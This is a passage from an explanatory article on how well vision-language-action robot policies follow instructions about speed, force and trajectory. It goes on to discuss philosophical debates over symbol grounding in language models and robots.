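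Some of the tests set numerical limits. In one reconstructed road scene, the car had to keep its speed between 3 and 7 km/h throughout a marked stretch in one version of the test, and between 8 and 12 km/h in the other. SimLingo managed both, but none of the eight systems completed any of the other 29 pairs from reconstructed scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 managed neither, although it drove without a collision in every reconstructed scene. In another scene, it received full marks for progress along the route both when told to keep its lane and when told to change lanes, but it failed to change lanes.

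Instructions about timing and order were harder still. The systems failed in all 504 runs that involved visiting two parking spaces in a set order, using a second option if the first was unavailable, or returning to a remembered place. They succeeded seven times with instructions to keep doing something until a particular event occurred.

You et al. also examined the paths that four systems predicted on recordings of real drives. Across 441 pairs of instructions, changing the words hardly changed the predicted path. The two reference paths were 4.0 m apart on average, while the predicted paths were only 0.18 to 0.36 m apart.

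### "Quickly" and "slowly"

"Slowly" has no fixed speed, but a robot told to move slowly should at least be slower than one told to move quickly. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on the 40 LIBERO tasks with "quickly" or "slowly" added to the instructions. Some instructions contained both words, such as picking something up quickly and then placing it slowly. π0.5 completed the task in 93.6% of runs. But among the successful runs that the researchers could compare, the speeds were in the right order only 52.6% of the time, about what a robot would achieve if it ignored the adverbs.

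The information was still present inside the network. Lee and colleagues averaged the vectors for "quickly" from 30 instructions, taken partway through π0.5's language network, and did the same for "slowly". Their system, TempoBridge, classifies a new word as fast or slow if its vector points in nearly the same direction as one of the averages. It then multiplies the gripper's displacement at each step by 1.3 for fast words or 0.7 for slow ones, leaving π0.5 unchanged. If the instruction contains both adverbs, a small additional network estimates when to switch speeds.

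This put the speeds in the right order 89.7% of the time, with almost no change in task success. In the median comparison, the fast movement was 1.58 times as fast as the slow one. The system also recognised words that the researchers had not used to build it. It classified "rapidly" and "swiftly" correctly 98.3% of the time and "at a slower pace" 95.0% of the time. It classified "carefully", which the researchers counted as slow, correctly only 57.9% of the time. This low score may not be entirely the system's mistake, because a careful movement is often slow but also gentle and keeps clear of other objects.

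π0.5 had learned enough from text to distinguish fast words from slow ones, but its training on demonstrations had not connected that distinction to speed. The researchers supplied the connection by choosing the factors 1.3 and 0.7, much as the programmer did who searched driving commands for the word "slowly".

### "Gently" and "firmly"

Words about force are an extra problem because camera images show force poorly and ordinary demonstrations often record only whether the gripper is open or closed. *TaF-VLA* (2026) notes that existing datasets also lack descriptions of touch and adds a description of the forces to each of its demonstrations.

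Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, created suitable examples by replaying LIBERO demonstrations in a simulator with touch sensors on the gripper. Once the fingers are in contact with an object, the gripping force is roughly

*F* = *K* × δ

where *K* is the stiffness of the gripper and δ is how much further the fingers would close if the object weren't there. If δ is 1 cm, a stiffness of 2,000 N/m gives a force of 20 N, and a stiffness of 200 N/m gives 2 N. The researchers could therefore replay the same movement with a strong or a weak grip. They added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for strong grips and "gently" or "softly" for weak ones. A policy trained on nine of these tasks produced the following results:

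| Adverb | Average grip force | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| firmly, tightly | 32.4 N | 86% |
| gently, softly | 3.7 N | 52% |
| lightly (not in training) | 14.5 N | 61% |
| forcefully (not in training) | 18.1 N | 64% |

The policy clearly distinguished the adverbs it had trained on. It succeeded less often with "gently" because objects slip when the robot grips them weakly, as instructed. When the researchers trained on gentle grips at a quarter of full strength instead of a tenth, success with gentle instructions rose to 79%.

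The two new adverbs had less effect. "Forcefully" produced a somewhat stronger grip than "lightly", and Wu and colleagues regard the forces as consistent with the words' meanings. But both forces were close to the middle of the range, and "lightly" produced about four times as much force as "gently". The policy may have been blending the two kinds of grip it had learned.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version without touch input, and it gripped almost equally hard for both kinds of adverb. They conclude that touch is essential, but this version had also learned only to open and close the gripper, not to predict forces. Another version without touch input did learn to predict forces, and it gripped with 30.4 N when told to be firm and 3.1 N when told to be gentle. Predicting force seems to matter more for the policy than receiving touch input, although the controller that carried out the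 policy's commands still measured the force at the fingertips.

Such data is harder to make outside a simulator. *Tacinf* (2026), which labels grips with the same four adverbs, notes that many real grippers don't allow this kind of adjustment, and it collects data with a separate device that has touch sensors. In both projects, the researchers decided which forces count as gentle. *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025) instead relies on ten participants, who produced forces to match phrases and described forces in words. The resulting model can turn a phrase into a curve of force over time, or a curve into a phrase.

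The way a policy represents movements may also blur such distinctions. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that developers design these representations to reproduce movements accurately and assume that this also preserves the differences that language describes. A push and a shove can follow nearly the same path and differ mainly in a brief burst of acceleration. A compressed version of the movement could lose much of that burst and still have a small average error in position.

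### A vocabulary of movements

Robots do better with instructions about how to move when developers train them on a known set of movement phrases. In *RT-H*, the policy chooses a phrase such as "move arm left" before it moves. A person who sees that the arm is about to miss can type a different phrase to replace it. The researchers can later train the policy on these corrections. The policy can already make the movements that go with the phrases, so it mainly has to learn which phrase to choose.

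In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extended the vocabulary of commands to include task steps, points in the camera image, and lists of points for the gripper to pass through. They generated nearly two million such commands from demonstrations that originally had about 38,000 task labels. When a person chose the commands and could change them every two seconds or more, the robot completed nearly all the test tasks. Each type of command on its own also worked better than the original task label. Points worked best for unfamiliar objects, which the policy might not recognise by name, and movement phrases worked best for tasks involving spatial relations.

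In these tests the person could watch the robot and compensate for its errors, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the robot obeyed each command exactly. When told to "move left", for example, the arm tended to move towards an object on the left instead of just moving left. This helps if the person wants the object, but not if they want the arm out of the way.

A vision-language model can also choose the commands. After the robot confused a vegetable with a hammer in one test, the model generated a command to move right and up to the hammer's handle. A model limited to steps such as "reach for the hammer" could only repeat the command that had just failed.

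Physical Intelligence's π0.7 receives some of its information about how to move as labels instead of sentences. Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. A user can then ask for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. Without these labels, the robot completed fewer tasks per hour. Ai and colleagues argue that more detailed text would not be enough, because some differences in quality are subtle or hard to put into words. But the speed label applies to a whole recording, so a user cannot use it to ask the robot to slow down only near the glasses.

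### Reshaping an existing trajectory

If the robot already has a complete trajectory, a program can change it on request without planning the task again. To make a movement slower, it can keep the path and stretch the timing:

new position at time *t* = old position at time *t*/*k*

With *k* = 1.5, the movement takes half as long again and every speed falls by a third. "Further from the vase" changes the path instead. A simple method moves each point **p** of the path away from the vase:

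**p**(new) = **p** + *b* exp(−*r*²/2σ²) **n**

Here *r* is the distance from the point to the centre of the vase, **n** is the direction away from the centre, *b* is the largest shift, and σ determines how quickly the shift fades with distance. If *b* is 8 cm and σ is 10 cm, a point 10 cm from the centre moves about 5 cm further away, while a point 30 cm from the centre moves only about 1 mm. The cup therefore passes the vase with more room but starts and ends in almost the same place.

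The language part of the problem is choosing the right change and its size. *OVITA* describes two earlier approaches. LaTTe trains a network to turn the words, the scene and the old trajectory into a new trajectory. ExTraCT matches the words to functions that deform the path using hand-designed features. OVITA itself accepts more open-ended requests, such as moving slightly closer to a punching bag while following a trapezoidal velocity profile, in which the speed rises steadily, stays constant and then falls. *Trajectory Adaptation using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that similarly handles numerical changes and multi-step requests without special training.

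To follow a request about distance, a robot also needs to know the shapes of objects. A path 50 cm from the centre of a table that is 120 cm wide may still pass over the table. According to *GELATO* (2025), earlier methods treated objects as single points. *GELATO* uses their full shape and orientation instead. It also combines several requests, which may conflict if the robot has to keep away from both the table and the wall.

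These methods change an existing movement, so they don't have to interpret the task from scratch, and a person or a program can inspect the new path before the robot moves. A VLA gives them less to reshape, because it typically produces only about a second of movement at a time. TempoBridge can adjust the speed of each action chunk as it comes, but a detour around a vase may have to begin several chunks before the cup reaches it.

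## Does a robot that obeys a command understand it?

If engineers fixed every failure described so far, a robot arm would always choose the right object, and would slow down or grip gently when told to. Harnad's question would still be open, because Searle's man inside the robot also carries out every command without understanding any of them. The recent argument about this question mostly concerns language models, but it applies to robots too, since many robots that follow commands today contain one.

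### Borrowed meaning

Luciano Floridi, who proposed the zero semantical commitment condition with Taddeo, thinks that language models get round the symbol grounding problem without solving it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the arrows between them. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On one route, a person consults texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a language model and interprets its output. If *h* is the person's situation, the model succeeds when

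*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

Here *P*_AI(*h*) is the set of claims the person would read in the output, and *P*_human(*h*) is the set a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. Suppose someone asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" succeeds even though it leaves out water, but a model that adds soil fails. A model that refuses to answer always succeeds, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

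This formula measures reliability. The argument about meaning depends on another arrow in the diagram, which represents experience and runs directly from people to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and a person performs even its last step, which is to read a string such as "Paris is the capital of France" as a claim about Paris.

Floridi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of grounding that people have. Perceptual grounding comes from sensing and acting. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen and felt snow, and someone who understands "grasp" has closed their fingers around things. Causal-informational grounding consists of reliable channels that carry information from a thing to a person's representation of it. Normative-social grounding comes from taking part in a community whose members ask each other for reasons and hold each other responsible for what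 they say. According to the paper, language models have none of these themselves, but they pick up regularities that exist in text because people who have this grounding wrote it.

The diagram does not prove this, because Floridi and colleagues chose to draw the experience arrow for people and leave it out for models. In a footnote, they describe the arrow's role as mainly conceptual. The verdict is also more convincing for some kinds of grounding than for others. A model trained only on text clearly has no senses, and nobody can hold it responsible for a false statement. But information from snow may still reach it through people's sentences about snow, which depend partly on what snow is like.

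### Can text connect a word to the world?

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) builds on this point. People who describe a hiking trip tend to use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they meet those things together. Patterns among things therefore cause patterns among words. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that having the right patterns, caused in the right way, may be all a language model needs for its words to have meaning.

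Their evidence is that networks trained separately on text, images and other data arrange concepts in similar ways. In one experiment they review, researchers matched a vision network to a language network without using any paired words and images. The resulting classifier correctly named 51.1% of the pictures in a ten-category test, compared with 10% by chance.

The relations between words can match the relations between directions without settling which way a robot should move. If everyone swapped the words "left" and "right", nearly all the relations between words would stay the same, but a robot that obeyed the old meanings would push every cup the wrong way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the general objection that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world.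 The paper also describes an experiment in which language models received a few examples of how direction words matched positions on a grid made of text characters. GPT-3 could then use related words correctly in new grids, even rotated ones. The model apparently already represented how the directions relate to one another, and the examples showed it how to match them to the grid.

Ramidi and Scharp can answer that they require the right causes as well as the right pattern. But then understanding depends heavily on the causes, and a theory has to explain which causes are the right ones.

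### The vector grounding problem

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière try to supply that explanation. Language models compute with vectors instead of the rule-governed symbols Harnad had in mind, but one can equally ask how a vector could be about a dog. Researchers use "grounding" for several relations, including links between words, links between words and a database, and agreement between two speakers about what they are discussing. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, as central.

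They count Harnad's proposal as sensorimotor grounding, and object that it only connects the word "horse" to images and movements inside the same system, without explaining how those images are about horses. This seems a little unfair to Harnad, whose icons are connected to the horse by a causal chain. But a causal chain alone is not enough. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire without being a statement that could be wrong.

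Their account therefore requires an internal state to carry information about something in the world, and to exist in the system because carrying that information was useful. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. If one fires where there is no edge, that is an error, because the neuron is not doing what evolution selected it to do.

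In a blog post about their paper, whose final version appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a text-only model could meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world through the people who wrote it, much as most of us know about quarks only through books and teachers. Further training to give accurate answers then favours internal states that track the facts. More tentatively, the two philosophers suggest that training a model only to predict text may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that encode the position on the board, and changing those states changes the predicted move.

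None of this is meant to show that the models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that a grounded model's internal state could be wrong about the world, not just unusual compared with other text. FOTOC, the laboratory robot Taddeo and Floridi imagined, did not achieve even this modest result.

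### Harnad's reply

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad argues that vectors don't change the symbol grounding problem, because vector algebra is itself the manipulation of arbitrary symbols. He also says that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, although his 1990 paper asked how meaning could be intrinsic to a system. He now uses a more practical standard, by which the word "apple" is directly grounded for a person who can recognise and handle apples.

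Most words don't need this, because they can inherit their grounding through a description, as "zebra" does. Harnad now calls this indirect grounding. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour this way, using words they grounded through their other senses and their own actions.

Harnad concludes that a text-only model has no indirectly grounded words because it has no directly grounded ones. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) replies to Floridi and colleagues that such models are "cheating" on Turing's written test by drawing on nearly everything people have written. He adds that a teacher's words need to be grounded only for the learner. A language model could therefore teach the word "zebra" to a robot that had grounded "horse" and "stripes", even if none of these words meant anything to the model.

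Harnad and the two philosophers agree that the connection between words and things is what matters, but disagree about whether a system can have that connection entirely through other people. A text-only model fails if the test is what it can do with an apple, but might pass if the test is whether one of its internal states has the function of tracking apples.

### Grounding in the middle layers

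Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for grounding inside networks. They trained small language models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what was happening. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so the tokens themselves did not link "book" in a description of the scene to "book" in a conversation.

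In a typical test, the notes say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the probability that the network gave to the spoken word "book" as the next word. They compared this with its probability when the notes mentioned a toy or some other object instead:

gain = log *P*(word | matching scene) − log *P*(word | different scene)

The average gain covered 100 nouns, each tested in ten contexts with the other 99 nouns as mismatches. It became clearly positive in transformers and another recent type of network, but hardly rose in LSTMs, an older type. Early in training, frequent pairing of the two tokens explained part of the gain. Its influence later declined while the gain kept growing, so the transformers had learned more than which tokens often appear together.

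The researchers then traced the effect to particular attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. In a 12-layer transformer, these heads were mostly around layers 7 and 8 and carried information from the scene word to the place where the network predicts the spoken word. Late in training, switching off about seven of them raised the average surprisal (−log *P*) of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads gave 4.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct word fell by more than half when the relevant heads were switched off.

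This is good evidence of a specific mechanism, but "grounding" here means much less than it does for Harnad. The notes about the scene are themselves words that a person wrote, so the network learned to connect one set of tokens with another, as one could with two dictionaries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study can be seen as investigating how symbols connect with each other. They also found a similar, somewhat weaker effect with photographs, which they processed with a vision network trained without text. A real book does determine what a photograph of it shows, but the network only had to predict a noun, not do anything with a book.

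Floridi and colleagues reply to this study that an image file is also a representation made by people, so the network still connects one representation with another. The same argument may rule out grounding in people, since a human brain receives only signals from the eyes and skin, not snow itself. Floridi and colleagues answer that people experience the world and don't merely process data from it. But this makes grounding depend on conscious experience, which no study of attention heads could detect.

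### What does a body add?

In 1990 Harnad discussed motor skills only in a footnote. He now says the motor side is critical, because a learner finds out which things belong to a category by trying to do the right thing with them and getting feedback from the result. A camera would give a language model more to describe, but not this kind of practice.

In *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?* (2024), Harnad responds to the company Figure's demonstration of a talking robot that used a language model from OpenAI. He calls the robot a toy and says that it is "still ungrounded". He would change his mind if it could do the same kind of thing with anything it could talk about. He also thinks that engineers are working in the wrong direction when they start with a language model and add robotic skills to it. A child starts with the skills and later learns from words.

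We can judge whether a robot understands a command by what it can do or by how it came to be able to do it. The Total Turing Test uses only what the robot can do, so a robot that passed would count as grounded even if its builders had started with a language model. Harnad claims that builders who start there can't produce such a robot, but this is a prediction about engineering, and better robots could prove it wrong.

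Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a body matters in itself. In their 2023 paper, they imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement the person makes. Engineers collect such recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict what comes next. This network would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's contact with the world. A robot policy trained by imitation learning is in a partly similar position, because it learns from recordings of movements that a person chose.

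The imagined network can continue a recording of someone pushing a cup, but no real cup affects the continuation. When a VLA controls a robot, the next camera image shows whether the cup has moved, and the robot's next movements depend on that image. However, in ordinary imitation learning the network's weights do not change while it acts. If it pushes the cup off the table, it can respond to the new scene, but it does not learn from the mistake.

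### A robot trained on labelled demonstrations

A VLA trained on many demonstrations labelled "push the cup to the left" fails the zero semantical commitment condition and does not fit action-based semantics, because people supplied the words and chose the movements. The same is true of the arm that a person guides through fifty pushes.

But the robot does not get all its information from people or text. When it reaches for a cup, it locates the cup with its own camera and uses that information to move. The idea of borrowed meaning therefore fits "push" better than "the cup over there", because the boundary between pushing and shoving comes from the people who steered the arm.

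Such a robot has some direct grounding by Harnad's practical standard if it can reliably recognise cups and push them when told to. But relatively few words would be grounded this way, and the robot would not have learned them through the trial and error that Harnad thinks is needed. The word "cup" may also be better grounded than "push", because captioned images help the robot only with recognition.

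In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models more promising than a language model that gives orders to a separate controller. They say that training these VLAs favours at least some internal states because those states help the system choose actions that achieve a result. This seems broadly right, but imitation learning favours such states only indirectly. The training program scores a movement by how closely it resembles the demonstrated one, whether or not it would have moved the cup. Success still influences training because people normally keep the demonstrations that worked. A robot that learns from rewards, as in Tinker and colleagues' simulation, meets the condition more directly.

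We can also use the condition to ask what a particular word in a VLA is about. A policy can learn one group of LIBERO tasks without using the word "bowl". That training gives none of the policy's internal states the function of tracking bowls, though the earlier training on captioned images may have done so. When an instruction mostly serves to select a familiar movement, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the state it produces may be about that movement more than about the objects named. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts. In such a policy, "put the bowl on the plate" could mean something closer to "make the movement that goes with this sentence".

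Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune the simple controllers that keep motors on target to produce successful behaviour. If tuning gives a VLA's states meaning, it should do the same for a motor controller's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents something very simple, such as how far a joint is from its target, since they don't claim that representation amounts to understanding. But the example shows that their standard for representation is far from what most people mean by understanding a command.

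Floridi and colleagues set a higher standard, and say that today's robots fall well short of it. In their view, a robot learning to handle objects is still processing sensor data, and lacks the experience and social setting in which people learn what actions mean. Commands illustrate the social part. If a person told to push a cup gently smashes it, we can ask why, and the person can apologise or claim to have misheard, whereas if a VLA smashes the cup, we hold its owner or maker responsible. Floridi and colleagues concede that philosophers disagree about whether a rich enough connection between sensing and acting could ever amount to grounding.

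### What a test of behaviour can settle

A behavioural test can provide evidence against grounding. If someone swaps the cup and the bowl, and the robot reaches for the bowl when told to pick up the cup, then the word "cup" is not guiding its movement in the way Harnad requires. This conclusion does not depend on any view about experience or responsibility.

Success is harder to interpret, because people can accept the same result and disagree about what it means. GPT-6 Astra usually put the right object in the right container when it steered Toloka's robot. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, connecting a language model to a robot does not in itself give the model's words any new connection to things, so whatever Astra's words referred to during the test, they already referred to beforehand because of its training. By Harnad's account, the success is a small part of what the Total Turing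 Test requires.

Harnad concedes that even passing that whole test would not prove that the robot has a mind. In *Language writ large* (2025), he says that a language model lacks the feeling of understanding, as well as the connection between its words and the things they refer to. A robot could acquire that connection, but nobody can explain why doing everything people do should require the feeling.

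### Do people need their bodies to understand verbs?

The claim that understanding action words requires a body rests partly on evidence about people. Floridi and colleagues say that understanding "grasp" involves motor schemas for grasping. Arthur Glenberg and Vittorio Gallese (2012) developed a detailed theory of this kind in *Action-based language*. They start from a model of movement in which the brain has controllers, which produce motor commands, and predictors, which estimate what the body will sense as a result. In their theory, language uses the same controllers and predictors. A person who hears "push the cup" activates the controller for pushing without moving, and the predictor estimates what the person would sense while pushing the cup.

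A well-known experiment seemed to support this view. In *Grounding language in action* (2002), Glenberg and Michael Kaschak had people judge whether sentences made sense and answer by moving a hand to a button either nearer to the body or farther away. "Open the drawer" describes a movement towards the body, and "close the drawer" a movement away from it. People responded faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. Psychologists called this the action-sentence compatibility effect and took it as a sign that understanding the sentence had already prepared a movement.

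A much larger test did not reproduce the effect. In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence Compatibility Effect*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2022) fixed their methods and analysis in advance and ran one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. None found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Glenberg was one of the researchers, so hostility or ignorance of the original method can't easily explain the failure.

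This null result removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence that people prepare a movement when they read about one. The experiment tests only whether reading a sentence speeds up one kind of hand movement, so the motor system could still play a part in understanding verbs. Even a positive result could have shown only that understanding a sentence affects movement, not that people need the motor system to understand it.

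The failure is also weaker evidence against Harnad's theory than against Glenberg and Gallese's. Their theory describes what happens each time someone understands a sentence, while Harnad's describes how words get connected to things in the first place. A child could learn "push" by pushing things and later understand the word without rehearsing a push. Harnad also doesn't require practice with every verb, so someone who has never skied can learn what "ski" means from a description.

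*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and several language models rate about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing sets. In one, 829 people rated features such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a concept through each sense and through actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the legs. The models' ratings were most similar to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less similar on sensory features, and least similar on motor features. Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision.

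These results suggest that text conveys less about how people use their bodies than about how pleasant they find things. But rating how much a word involves the legs is different from understanding the word. A person who uses a wheelchair might rate "kick" differently from a footballer, and we would still say both know what it means. The comparison also can't show that a body is necessary, since the models differ from people in many other ways. If training on images improves the visual ratings, training on movement might improve the motor ones. Researchers could test this by giving a language model the same questions before and after it learns to control a robot.
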